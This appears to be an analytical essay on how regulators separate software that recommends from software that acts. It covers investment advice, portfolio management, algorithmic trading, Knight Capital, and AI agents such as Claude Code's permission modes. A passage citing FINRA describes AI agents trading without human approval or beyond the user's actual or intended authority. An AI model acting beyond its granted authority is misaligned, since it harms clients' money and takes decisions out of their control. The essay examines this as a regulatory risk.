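# Recommendation and Action in Regulation, and Where Autonomous AI Agents Fall

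## Recommendation, action and why the law separates them

Regulators in finance, medicine and road traffic attach different duties to software that advises a person and software that acts for that person, and some newer laws on artificial intelligence draw a similar distinction. For example, one program might display the message "sell these shares" and leave the investor to place the order or ignore the advice, while another sends the sell order to the market itself. The duties differ even though both programs may run the same analysis on the same prices and, if it is wrong, may cost the investor the same amount of money. The distinction is harder to maintain now that one general-purpose AI system can both advise and act, sometimes within a single session.

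A recommendation is an output that has no effect until a person acts on it. An action is an output that takes effect without a further human step, such as placing an order on an exchange, sending an email or deleting a file. An approval step, where the system stops until a person accepts or rejects its proposal, makes the distinction less clear. A program that fills in a sell order and waits for a click has so far produced only a recommendation, but clicking requires far less of the investor than phoning a broker would.

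An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools to change things outside the conversation, for example by placing an order or sending a form. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of such systems. The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would supply one for consumer products. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill covers programs that plan, act and use tools to finish a task rather than answer a single prompt, and it would let users limit and revoke the authority they give these programs.

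### How an agent works

A language model by itself produces only text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, explains how that text comes to have effects. The programmer's application sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model may answer with a tool call, a short structured text that names one of the tools and fills in its inputs. The application's code then runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. The model either writes a final answer or calls another tool, and the cycle repeats.

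For an investor's agent, the tool might be called "place order", and the inputs might be "sell", a company's name and the number 200. That text does not move any shares by itself. The application could pass it to a broker, print it on the screen or discard it. In this narrow sense, a model's output is only ever a recommendation, and the software around the model determines whether it becomes an action. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) calls this software "scaffolding", which is the usual term.

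Between the tool call and the tool stands a set of permission checks. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the main one in Claude Code, the company's agent for programming. Rules that forbid particular tools come early and hold in every mode. The software then applies the permission mode, a general setting for the whole session. After that it looks for rules that approve particular tools in advance, and a call that is still undecided can go to a function of the developer's own, which may put the question to a person, as Anthropic explains in its documentation for developers. The modes differ mainly in how much reaches the user:

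| Permission mode | What happens to a proposed action |
|---|---|
| Plan | The agent reads, explores and writes a proposal; edits normally wait until the user approves the plan |
| Manual | The agent stops and asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits to files in the working folder go ahead; most other commands still need the user's approval |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in the user's place |
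| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs without a check |

In a terminal, a key press moves the session from one of the common modes to the next. The model's training and abilities stay the same. In plan mode it works out a change and describes it, and in auto mode it makes the change. If the same agent were connected to a brokerage account instead of a folder of code, the key press would turn one of the two programs in the investor's example into the other.

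Two design details matter for any rule that relies on a human between recommendation and action. First, since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, with exceptions such as organisations that have applied a configuration for US health-privacy law. A programmer who installs the tool and changes nothing will therefore usually get one that acts rather than advises. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Second, a single approval can cover many actions. In manual mode the user decides on single actions, but a user who accepts a plan can switch the session to auto mode with the same answer, which then covers a long run of edits that nobody sees beforehand.

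Osmond and Jego conclude from this kind of architecture that regulators look for autonomy in the wrong place. They argue that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one has a great deal if it runs in a loop with permission to write to a database. They also argue that autonomy is not a matter of degree but a structural change from giving one answer to repeating a cycle of tool calls. Claude Code's modes support their point about permissions but suggest that autonomy does come in degrees. The cycle runs even in plan mode, and the modes differ in the share of calls that take effect without a person, which can be small or large. Interface seems more accurate in treating agency as gradual, depending on how loosely a user can state the goal, how much the system's actions can affect, and how well it adapts when circumstances change.

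### Why advice gets lighter treatment

The most obvious reason the law separates recommendation from action is that advice causes harm only if a person chooses to follow it. An investor advised to sell can wait, ask someone else or sell only half. Much of private law assumes that people have this chance to decide. The Regulatory Review notes that tort law, which governs compensation for harm, traditionally relies on a clear causal link between a human intention and the damage, and that consumer law assumes buyers read disclosures before deciding. Neither assumption fits an agent that buys things without meaningful review by its user.

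But the choice only matters if the customer actually makes it. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a case much like the investor's two programs. A company called AVCO sold Recurrence, a program that flashed "buy" and "sell" signals for futures contracts in Swiss francs and Japanese yen. Customers placed the trades themselves, but AVCO's marketing told them to follow the signals "with no second-guessing". The court held that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, did not differ materially from a system whose signals triggered trades electronically, because the customer was only a conduit. AVCO therefore had to register as a commodity trading adviser, and the constitutional protection of free speech did not exempt it.

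Some customers doubtless used Recurrence as a source of information and made their own decisions, and for them its output might well have been protected speech. The court therefore sent the injunction back to be narrowed to automatic trading systems. It also noted that people often give each other orders, as doctors do to patients and diners to waiters, and that each such case needs its own analysis. The same word on the same screen could thus be advice to one customer and a trigger for another, depending largely on the seller's instructions.

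Another reason for leniency is that the law can hold the person who takes the advice responsible. A doctor who follows a program's suggestion can lose their licence or be sued by the patient. Interface applies this reasoning in a liability proposal that makes the user responsible for most of what an agent does while it performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and shifts responsibility towards the developer as the user's control shrinks. That seems right where the user has real control, but they may not have it even when the software only recommends. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer who sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share their revenue, through instructions the user never sees. The same instructions could just as easily skew a list of suggestions, and the shopper who picked from it would still appear, on paper, to have made the choice.

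The person may also catch mistakes. An investor may know that the shares secure a loan, or a doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, when the software has no record of it. Unlike the argument about responsibility, this one can be tested: researchers can check whether a person and a program together make fewer harmful errors than the program alone. The argument depends on the reviewer having time, knowledge and some willingness to disagree. Automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, reduces that willingness.

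In the United States, the law also separates recommendation from action because advice is often speech, and the First Amendment limits what government can do about speech. For investment advice, the central case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advisory firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, revoked its registration in 1981. He had several convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's funds. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular shares to buy, sell or hold, and the SEC sued to stop him. The largest newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers.

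The Court took the case to decide whether the First Amendment barred such an injunction, but it did not reach that question because five justices read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as exempting genuine publications of general and regular circulation. Lowe's newsletters qualified because they went to the public at large and were not tailored to any one client's portfolio. In a footnote, the majority considered it significant that the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' money or power to make decisions for their accounts. Justice White, writing for himself and two others, thought that the Act did cover Lowe but that the Constitution protected him. In his view, someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client is practising a profession, which the state may license, while someone who addresses the public without any such relationship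 is publishing.

Both opinions distinguish personal advice from impersonal advice, which is different from distinguishing advice from action. A newsletter fell outside the Act because every subscriber got the same one. An assistant that reads an investor's holdings and recommends selling one of them is much closer to the business Congress set out to regulate, even if it never makes a trade. *Lowe* also rests on the wording of one statute. The Second Circuit gave that as its reason for not applying the decision to Recurrence, which fell under a different law.

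For personal advice, the more important authority may now be the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, challenged the ban as it applied to her. Eight of the nine justices agreed that it regulated her speech based on viewpoint and that the lower courts should have reviewed it far more strictly. Under the ruling, a state cannot turn talk into conduct by calling it treatment. Laws aimed at conduct that restrict some speech incidentally remain easier to defend. The Court's example is a ban on outdoor fires that also stops people from burning flags in protest. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision dramatically shrinks the power of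 governments and professions to limit what professionals say.

How much of this applies to software is unsettled. *Chiles* concerned a human speaker and a law that favored one viewpoint, and it left intact the idea that a state may require qualifications. But in *Vartuli* the Second Circuit said that speech does not lose protection because it is delivered electronically. If courts take that view of AI systems, an American legislature will find it easier to restrict the orders an agent may execute than the opinions it may display. A rule that exempts advice for this reason does not have to assume that the advice is harmless.

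### Four stages behind two words

Engineers who study automation have long divided the work more finely than lawyers do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of task that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the investor's case, software might collect the prices, predict that the shares will fall, decide to sell and send the order.

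The program that displays "sell these shares" has already done three of these. It leaves the investor the last one, along with a chance to reconsider the decision. A program that only charts the share price also leaves the investor the decision and most of the analysis. A rule that classes both as "advice" ignores this difference in how much work is left to the person. A program can also act without deciding anything, as when a broker's app transmits an order exactly as the investor typed it.

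For the deciding stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale that Sheridan and the engineer William Verplank had devised in the 1970s. Three consecutive steps near the middle are close together. At the first, the computer suggests a single option. At the second, it carries out that option if the person approves. At the third, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. Only the second has an approval step in the strict sense, since at the third the system proceeds even if the person is asleep or in a meeting. Any line between recommendation and action has to fall somewhere among these steps.

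Regulators and scholars have used or proposed six tests for separating recommendation from action. In investment law, the test is whether the client has given someone else the authority to decide without checking with them each time. European trading rules apply once a computer sets any of an order's terms, such as timing, price or quantity. How US device law treats software that supports doctors depends partly on whether the clinician can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. In road traffic law, the test is whether the person or the vehicle's system is driving. For decisions about credit, jobs or housing, the test is how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. Several proposals for AI agents replace the single line with graded scales of autonomy or potential harm.

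## Who has authority to decide, in investment advice and portfolio management

Clients let other people trade with their money long before software could, and investment law already has a test for this arrangement, which is whether the client has handed over the decision. Someone who may trade without asking the client has discretionary authority, which brings further duties.

The test fits the reasons for treating advice leniently, since a client who has given up the decision can no longer catch a mistake before a trade is made. It is also fairly easy to apply, because a contract normally gives the firm its discretion and means the same thing whether an employee or a program picks the trades. But giving the firm the decision changes less than one might expect, particularly in Europe.

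### Advice and portfolio management in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, regulates both investment advice and portfolio management. Investment advice means giving a client personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments such as shares, bonds or fund units. A recommendation is personal if it concerns a particular step with a particular instrument, such as buying or holding one fund, and the firm either presents it as suitable for that client or bases it on the client's circumstances. A recommendation made only to the public is not personal. Portfolio management means managing investments at the firm's discretion under a mandate from the individual client.

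Suppose a client has 40,000 euros in a savings account and can choose among four services:

| Service | What the client does | EU category | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's website compares share funds with bond funds | Picks a fund and places an order | General information, no advice | Keep the information fair, clear and not misleading |
| An adviser tells the client to put 25,000 euros into a named fund | Decides, then places the order | Investment advice | Assess suitability and explain in writing how the advice fits the client |
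| An app recommends the same fund and prepares the order | Taps "accept" | Investment advice, plus handling of the order | The same, plus the usual duties for carrying out orders |
| A firm runs the whole 40,000 euros | Signs a mandate once | Portfolio management | Keep its trading decisions suitable and report to the client regularly |

To assess suitability, the firm must find out what the client knows about investing, how much they can afford to lose, what they want the money for, and how much risk they will tolerate. If the client needs 15,000 euros for a new roof in the spring, a recommendation to put everything into shares is unsuitable, even if the shares are good. The user of the bank's website gets no such check. If they order a complex product, the bank must ask whether they have the knowledge and experience to understand its risks. For an ordinary share fund they buy on their own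 initiative, the bank can skip that question too, provided it warns them.

The biggest increase in duties therefore comes with the move from the website to the adviser, who must check that the investment suits the client even though the client still makes every decision. The mandate adds less, though its additions are sensible because the client no longer watches each trade. The manager must send periodic statements, usually every quarter, and must tell the client by the end of the business day if the portfolio has lost 10% since the start of the reporting period (here, a fall to 36,000 euros). The manager also may not keep commissions from the companies whose funds it buys. Advisers face this ban only if they call their advice independent.

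The one-tap service legally counts as investment advice, because the definition of a personal recommendation doesn't depend on how much effort it takes to accept one. This classification is defensible as long as the suitability check happens before the tap. It would be much less defensible if the law relied on the client's own judgment to stop a bad trade.

### Brokers, advisers and discretion in the United States

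In the United States, brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since June 2020, whenever they recommend a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer. The rule does not define "recommendation". The SEC considers the facts of each case, including whether the customer could reasonably take a message as a call to action and how closely the broker tailored it to that customer. When making a recommendation, the broker must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. It must disclose its fees, disclose and address conflicts of interest, take reasonable care over the recommendation, and maintain compliance procedures. Unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account, its duty generally ends there, and it does not have to tell the customer if a fund it recommended later becomes a poor choice.

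An investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty throughout the relationship, which can include monitoring. Brokers who give advice are not considered advisers if the advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC took the position that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not incidental, although temporary or limited discretion may be. A broker who can trade a client's money at will must therefore generally register as an adviser, whereas one who proposes the same trades and waits for the client's approval can remain a broker.

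Under Rule 3260 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, a broker may exercise discretion only if the customer has authorised one or more named individuals in writing and the firm has accepted the account as discretionary. An order to buy 200 shares of a named company does not count as discretionary if the broker chooses only the time or price, normally within the same day. European rules on algorithmic trading, by contrast, apply when a computer chooses the time or price of an order.

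Someone can control an account without having formal authority over it, and American law sometimes treats that control as decisive. The Securities Exchange Act's definition of investment discretion includes people who in fact decide what an account buys and sells, even if someone else is responsible for those decisions. FINRA also used to require proof that a broker controlled an account, formally or in practice, before it could treat a long series of trades as excessive. Regulation Best Interest dropped that condition for retail customers, and FINRA removed it from its own rule in 2020. The change makes sense because a customer pays the same commissions on pointless trades whether or not they approved them. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in *Vartuli*, where the customers placed every trade themselves.

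### When the client consents only once

Robo-advisers have used software to exercise authority over clients' portfolios for more than a decade. A typical one asks the client to fill in a questionnaire, converts the answers into a risk score and assigns a mix of index funds. Suppose our client's mix is 60% shares and 40% bonds, or 24,000 and 16,000 euros. If the shares gain 25% and the bonds stay flat, the account is worth 46,000 euros, of which about 65% is now in shares. To restore the mix, the program sells 2,400 euros of shares and buys bonds without asking the client, who may not notice the sale.

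Regulators have mostly declined to create a separate category for automated services. The EU's detailed rules under MiFID II make the investment firm responsible for assessing suitability, and automating some or all of the service does not reduce that responsibility. In 2017, SEC staff similarly advised that robo-advisers registered as investment advisers owe the same fiduciary duty as human ones. The questionnaire is the hard part, because a human manager might hear in conversation about an expense such as a client's roof, while a program receives that information only if a question covers it.

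The authority test still matters for robo-advisers, because they can either ask the client to approve each rebalancing or trade without asking. In the EU, the first is investment advice and the second is portfolio management, even when the program calculates the same 2,400-euro sale. Claude Code's manual and auto modes differ in a similar way, but with a robo-adviser, a licensed firm must assess suitability in either mode.

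Copy trading is harder to classify. The client chooses another investor on a platform and allocates, say, 5,000 euros, and the platform repeats that investor's trades in the client's account in proportion. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, has held since 2012 that this is portfolio management if the trades are copied without further action by the client, even though the client arguably keeps the decision by choosing whom to follow and being able to stop at any time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes the same view. If the client must confirm each trade, the service may instead be investment advice, depending on whether it amounts to a personal recommendation.

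ESMA's position seems right, because the client has decided whom to trust but not what to buy. The copied investor's next trade may be in something the client has never heard of. ESMA's position also puts the duty on the platform, which can assess the client, rather than on the copied investor, who may not know the client exists. In US terms, subscribers who linked their brokerage accounts to a newsletter would give it the authority over their money that the Supreme Court found missing in *Lowe*.

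### Guidance, targeted support and general-purpose AI in the UK

The UK draws finer distinctions among services that inform or advise clients without acting for them. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options without making a personal recommendation. Full advice is a personal recommendation based on the person's circumstances, and only FCA-authorised firms may give it. Between the two is targeted support, which lets authorised firms make recommendations on pensions and investments to groups of consumers with common characteristics. For instance, a firm might suggest a type of fund to everyone who holds a large amount of cash, has no expensive debts and will not need the money for five years. Targeted support aims to reach people who never see an adviser, as only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice.

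In *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills (2026), an executive director at the FCA, examined for the regulator how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He found that general-purpose AI puts pressure on this arrangement. A chatbot from an unauthorised provider can ask about a person's savings, debts and plans, then recommend something more personal than targeted support allows. Licensed firms told the review that the rules restrict them from offering similar help.

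Mills set out five roles for the human, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within agreed limits, and identified the role at which each part of UK regulation comes under strain. The rules that hold senior managers at financial firms responsible work well until AI starts preparing actions for approval. The regulatory perimeter, which determines which activities need authorisation, comes under strain one stage earlier, when AI recommends and the human still decides. This is a problem for the authority test because, if Mills is right, a major gap in consumer protection opens before the consumer has handed over any authority to decide.

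The regulatory perimeter depends on what a company does and whether it does so "by way of business", which Mills explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit and says tools built specifically for financial advice would probably fall inside it. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny, but concedes that there are legal complications.

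The objection has some force. If a chatbot recommends one named fund to someone because they have £40,000 in cash and need part of it in the spring, its answer has the content of a personal recommendation. A provider that charges for subscriptions also operates continuously and for profit. In the provider's favour, its business is general, and the user may have steered a writing and research tool towards investments. Mills saw no sign of technology firms trying to make financial services a core business. That may explain the FCA's restraint, but the recommendation is still personal to the user.

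EconoTimes describes a July 2026 FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought that regulation covered AI-generated financial information. Such information can contain costly errors. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites a Guardian report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the limit is £20,000.

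Mills recommended that the FCA study general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months of the review's publication in July 2026, and then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are. In October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quotes her warning that the technology can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Disclaimers may correct the 44%, but they don't improve the recommendation, and a user who lets the assistant trade will rarely see them.

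Mills found that two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, already let customers connect their own AI agents and have them carry out trading strategies based on set criteria. The review also commissioned a survey of 5,026 UK adults about three versions of an AI tool for personal finance. Of these, 36% said they would probably or definitely use a tool that only made recommendations, 30% one that took actions but asked permission each time, and 20% one that acted by itself on preset instructions or goals. The larger drop came when the tool no longer asked permission, which suggests that consumers, too, see handing over the decision as a bigger step than approving one the tool has prepared. Most respondents have never tried such products, though, and willingness to use the tool that acted by itself was higher, at 28%, among people who already use AI.

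### A broad instruction to an unlicensed assistant

Suppose the client uses none of the four services, connects a general-purpose assistant to an online brokerage account and types "put my 40,000 euros to work, but nothing too risky". The assistant buys three funds that afternoon and sells one of them in October. The client has handed over the decision, as they would have by signing a mandate.

They have not settled its terms. EU rules require a portfolio management agreement to state which types of instruments the manager may trade, the objectives, and the limits on the manager's discretion. The typed sentence leaves nearly all of this open. It might or might not cover the October sale, a fund that invests in cryptocurrency, or a further 5,000 euros that arrives in the account at Christmas. If the client later complains, the assistant's provider can point to "put my money to work" and the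 client to "nothing too risky".

On the brokers' side, FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists among the risks of AI agents that they may act without human validation and approval and may go beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". "Actual" and "intended" cover different failures. An agent exceeds its actual authority if it trades options when the customer allowed only funds. It exceeds its intended authority if it uses a permission the customer did grant, perhaps by accepting a default setting, for something the customer never had in mind. Account permissions can prevent the first failure, but whether the second has occurred depends on what the customer meant.

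In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, starts from the ordinary meaning of an agent as someone authorised to act for another. He writes that brokerage firms are beginning to explore AI agents, including agents that execute trades, and that they operate with varying degrees of human oversight. FINRA suggests that firms consider controls such as human oversight at chosen points, records of what agents do and decide, and limits on their behaviour. The post creates no new requirements, and FINRA relies on its existing rules, which it describes as technology-neutral. But Rule 3260 fits that approach poorly because it requires the customer to name an individual, and an AI agent is not one.

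These rules bind brokerage firms. When a customer brings their own agent, the broker may have recommended nothing and may have no discretion, so the order looks like one the customer placed personally. In Europe, the broker could often treat the purchase of an ordinary fund as the customer's own initiative and skip the suitability assessment. The customer would then have delegated decisions as in a managed account, with little more protection than someone reading the bank's website.

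The authority test correctly identifies that the client has handed over the decisions here, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for the results. With a robo-adviser, the firm that receives the mandate also owes the duties. With a general assistant, the provider can say that it supplies software, the broker can say that it carried out an order, and both can say that the client was in charge. Managing someone else's investments with discretion is already a regulated activity in UK law, and this is a better description of what the assistant is doing than "advice". It is unsettled whether the provider is managing the investments by way of business or the client is managing their own money with an unusually capable tool. The second reading becomes harder to defend as the instruction gets vaguer, because the client has made fewer of the decisions.

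Part of the problem is technical. Mills points out that UK open banking, which lets other companies access a customer's bank account, requires a person to click "approve" and cannot accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks. The UK also has no registry of companies that operate AI agents, so a firm cannot tell a legitimate agent from an impostor. Mills wants consumers to be able to give agents limited authority that they can revoke and that firms can check in real time. Rusu said in October that the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, but gave no deadline.

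Such a mandate would settle many disputes about scope. The client could cap each trade at 5,000 euros, exclude cryptocurrency and let the permission expire after a year, and the broker could reject any order outside those limits. But the mandate would not provide the suitability assessment. The broker could confirm that the assistant had permission to put all 40,000 euros into shares even if nobody had asked whether the client needed 15,000 of it for the roof.

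## Whether the machine sets any term of a trade

The rules on advice and discretionary authority protect the client whose money is at stake, while a separate set of EU rules protects the market that receives the order. This market test is the strictest of the six because it applies whenever a computer sets any term of the order, even if a person had full authority over the trade and approved it beforehand.

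### One machine-set parameter is enough

MiFID II, formally *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with "limited or no human intervention". A parameter is any term of an order, such as whether to place it, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only choose the trading venue (an exchange or similar market), confirm orders, process them without setting any parameter, or handle them after the trade.

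ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026, reads this definition broadly. Suppose an investment firm's software proposes buying 50,000 shares of a company at 20 euros each, split into 25 orders of 2,000 shares so that one large order does not push the price up. A trader looks over the plan and clicks "approve". The software has only made a recommendation until that click, but under ESMA's reading this is algorithmic trading because the software set the price. Splitting the purchase into smaller orders would also have been enough by itself.

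Now suppose the software had only displayed "this looks cheap", and the trader had chosen the number of shares, the price and the moment, and typed them in. That trade stays outside the definition. ESMA took this position in a short answer to firms, *Algorithmic trading* (2017), which exempts algorithms that merely inform a trader of an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. Several arrangements fall between these two:

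| What the software does | What the trader does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Displays "this looks cheap" | Chooses and enters every term | No |
| Picks the exchange that receives the order | Chooses and enters every term | No |
| Splits the order into 25 parts | Sets the total quantity and the price | Yes |
| Sets the price and splits the order | Clicks "approve" | Yes |
| Decides what to buy and how much | Carries out the order by hand | Yes, but exempt from most testing |

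The TRADE's *ESMA updates guidance on algorithmic trading* quotes ESMA's 2022 explanation that a plain router decides where an order goes "without changing any parameter of the order". Splitting an order, by contrast, changes the quantity and often the timing of what reaches the market.

A harder case is an alert that reads "buy 50,000 at 20 euros", which the trader then copies into the order form. The trader enters every term, but the software chose them. ESMA's exemption covers software that only points out an opportunity, and this alert also proposes a price and quantity. Treating the copied order as algorithmic would fit the Second Circuit's reasoning in *Vartuli*, where customers who passed on a program's signals were only a conduit. But this approach would be hard to enforce, because the firm's records would show an order that a person typed.

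### "Limited or no human intervention"

The obvious objection to ESMA's reading is that it makes part of the definition redundant. The FCA Handbook's *algorithmic trading* entry, which carries the definition over into UK rules, requires both that an algorithm determines individual parameters and that there is limited or no human intervention. If a machine-set price always satisfies both conditions, the second adds nothing to the first. Yet a trader who studies each proposal for ten minutes and rejects a third of them has surely intervened in the ordinary sense.

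ESMA anticipates this argument. It notes that many firms require a trader to authorise orders before submission, and that some may therefore deny that they trade algorithmically. It answers that an algorithm still determined the parameters, even if a person approved the order. It also points to the exclusion for systems "involving no determination of any trading parameters", and infers that a trade falls outside the definition only if people determine all of them. This doesn't strictly follow, because a system could fall outside the exclusion and still not meet the definition if a person was heavily involved.

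ESMA's position has better support in a regulation that the European Commission adopted to fill in the directive's details. In the version the UK retained, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces, a system counts as having no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". Under that wording, a person's final click does not change the classification if the machine made such a decision when it generated the order. That phrase fits a program with fixed rules better than a language model that works out its own approach to each task. ESMA still counts strategies driven by machine learning, however, and it would be odd to exempt software for being less predictable.

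*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, also supports ESMA's position. The European Commission adopted this technical standard, which sets out firms' duties in detail, in July 2016. One recital (an introductory paragraph that explains the law's purpose) exempts "pure investment decision algorithms" from testing if people carry out the resulting orders by non-automated means. Such algorithms would need no exemption if human execution already put them outside the definition.

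The recital also reintroduces the distinction between recommendation and action to determine which duties apply. That makes sense, because a person carrying out orders by hand cannot send thousands a minute. The distinction doesn't help the trader who clicked "approve", since the software then sends the 25 orders itself.

ESMA's briefing is a "nonbinding convergence tool" (ESMA, 2026), meant to align supervisory practices that had diverged. National supervisors do not have to justify departing from it. A firm that disagrees with the briefing can argue its case from the directive and the Commission's regulations. The words "limited or no human intervention" would give it a reasonable argument, but its position would be hard to reconcile with Article 18.

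A more practical complaint is that the test covers too much. ESMA observes that professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception, so the definition excludes very few professional trades. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body for the bond markets, argued in its *Reply form for the Consultation Paper* that technology in bond trading often does not fit the definition and does not carry the same risk of disrupting the whole market as it does in shares. RTS 6 partly addresses this complaint by scaling many duties to the nature, size and complexity of the firm's business.

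### Knight Capital

Regulators worry about software that splits orders, even if it doesn't decide what to buy, because it can cause large losses. The American case *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how a broker lost more than $460 million through software that made no investment decisions.

Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of trading in listed US shares. One of its systems took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the market. The system still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers,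 and Knight had no procedure that required a colleague to check.

On 1 August the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders for each. Over 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 per customer order, and bought and sold over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

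Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they generally did not read messages of that type. Senior staff then saw a large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The system sending the orders was not linked to that limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

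Requiring approval for each customer order would not have helped, because none of the 212 orders was faulty. Customers had chosen the shares and the amounts, and the error was in the number of child orders the machine sent to fill them. A test that considered only who decided to buy or sell would have classed Knight's system as harmless. This is the best argument for ESMA's low threshold, although it does not apply equally to every parameter. A program that suggests a price for a single order, which a trader then sends once, could not have caused losses in this way.

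### Testing, limits and the power to halt

RTS 6 requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it, in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also set limits in advance on how many instruments the algorithm trades, the value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the venues it sends orders to.

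Testing starts again after a material change. ESMA's examples include changes to how an algorithm sets prices or splits orders, its use in a new market, a replacement data feed, and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This matters for a firm that builds a trading tool on another company's language model, because the tool may propose different prices after the supplier updates the model, even if the firm has changed nothing.

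Each year the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

Once an algorithm is in use, the main protection is pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that stop an order before it reaches the market. A price collar might reject a bid of 200 euros for a share that trades at 20. Other limits cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm sends to a venue. A throttle switches the trading system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The throttle comes closest to what Knight needed, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem.

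ESMA divides pre-trade controls into hard blocks, which are compulsory, and soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A soft block warns the trader when an order approaches a limit. The trader may override it, preferably by re-entering the order's terms or doing something else more deliberate than dismissing a message. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot lift it alone or get around it by splitting the order. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

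The limits must cover the parent order as well as its parts. If the firm's maximum is 30,000 shares, a purchase of 50,000 exceeds it even when split into 25 orders of 2,000. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of the child orders against the parent, so that a faulty loop cannot keep buying after it has filled the order. Power Peg lost this check when Knight moved its counter.

Finally, the firm must monitor its algorithms while they trade, with alerts within five seconds of an event, and must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". To use this power well, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and Knight was completing nearly 1,500 a second on average, so automatic limits matter more here than a person's ability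 to cancel orders.

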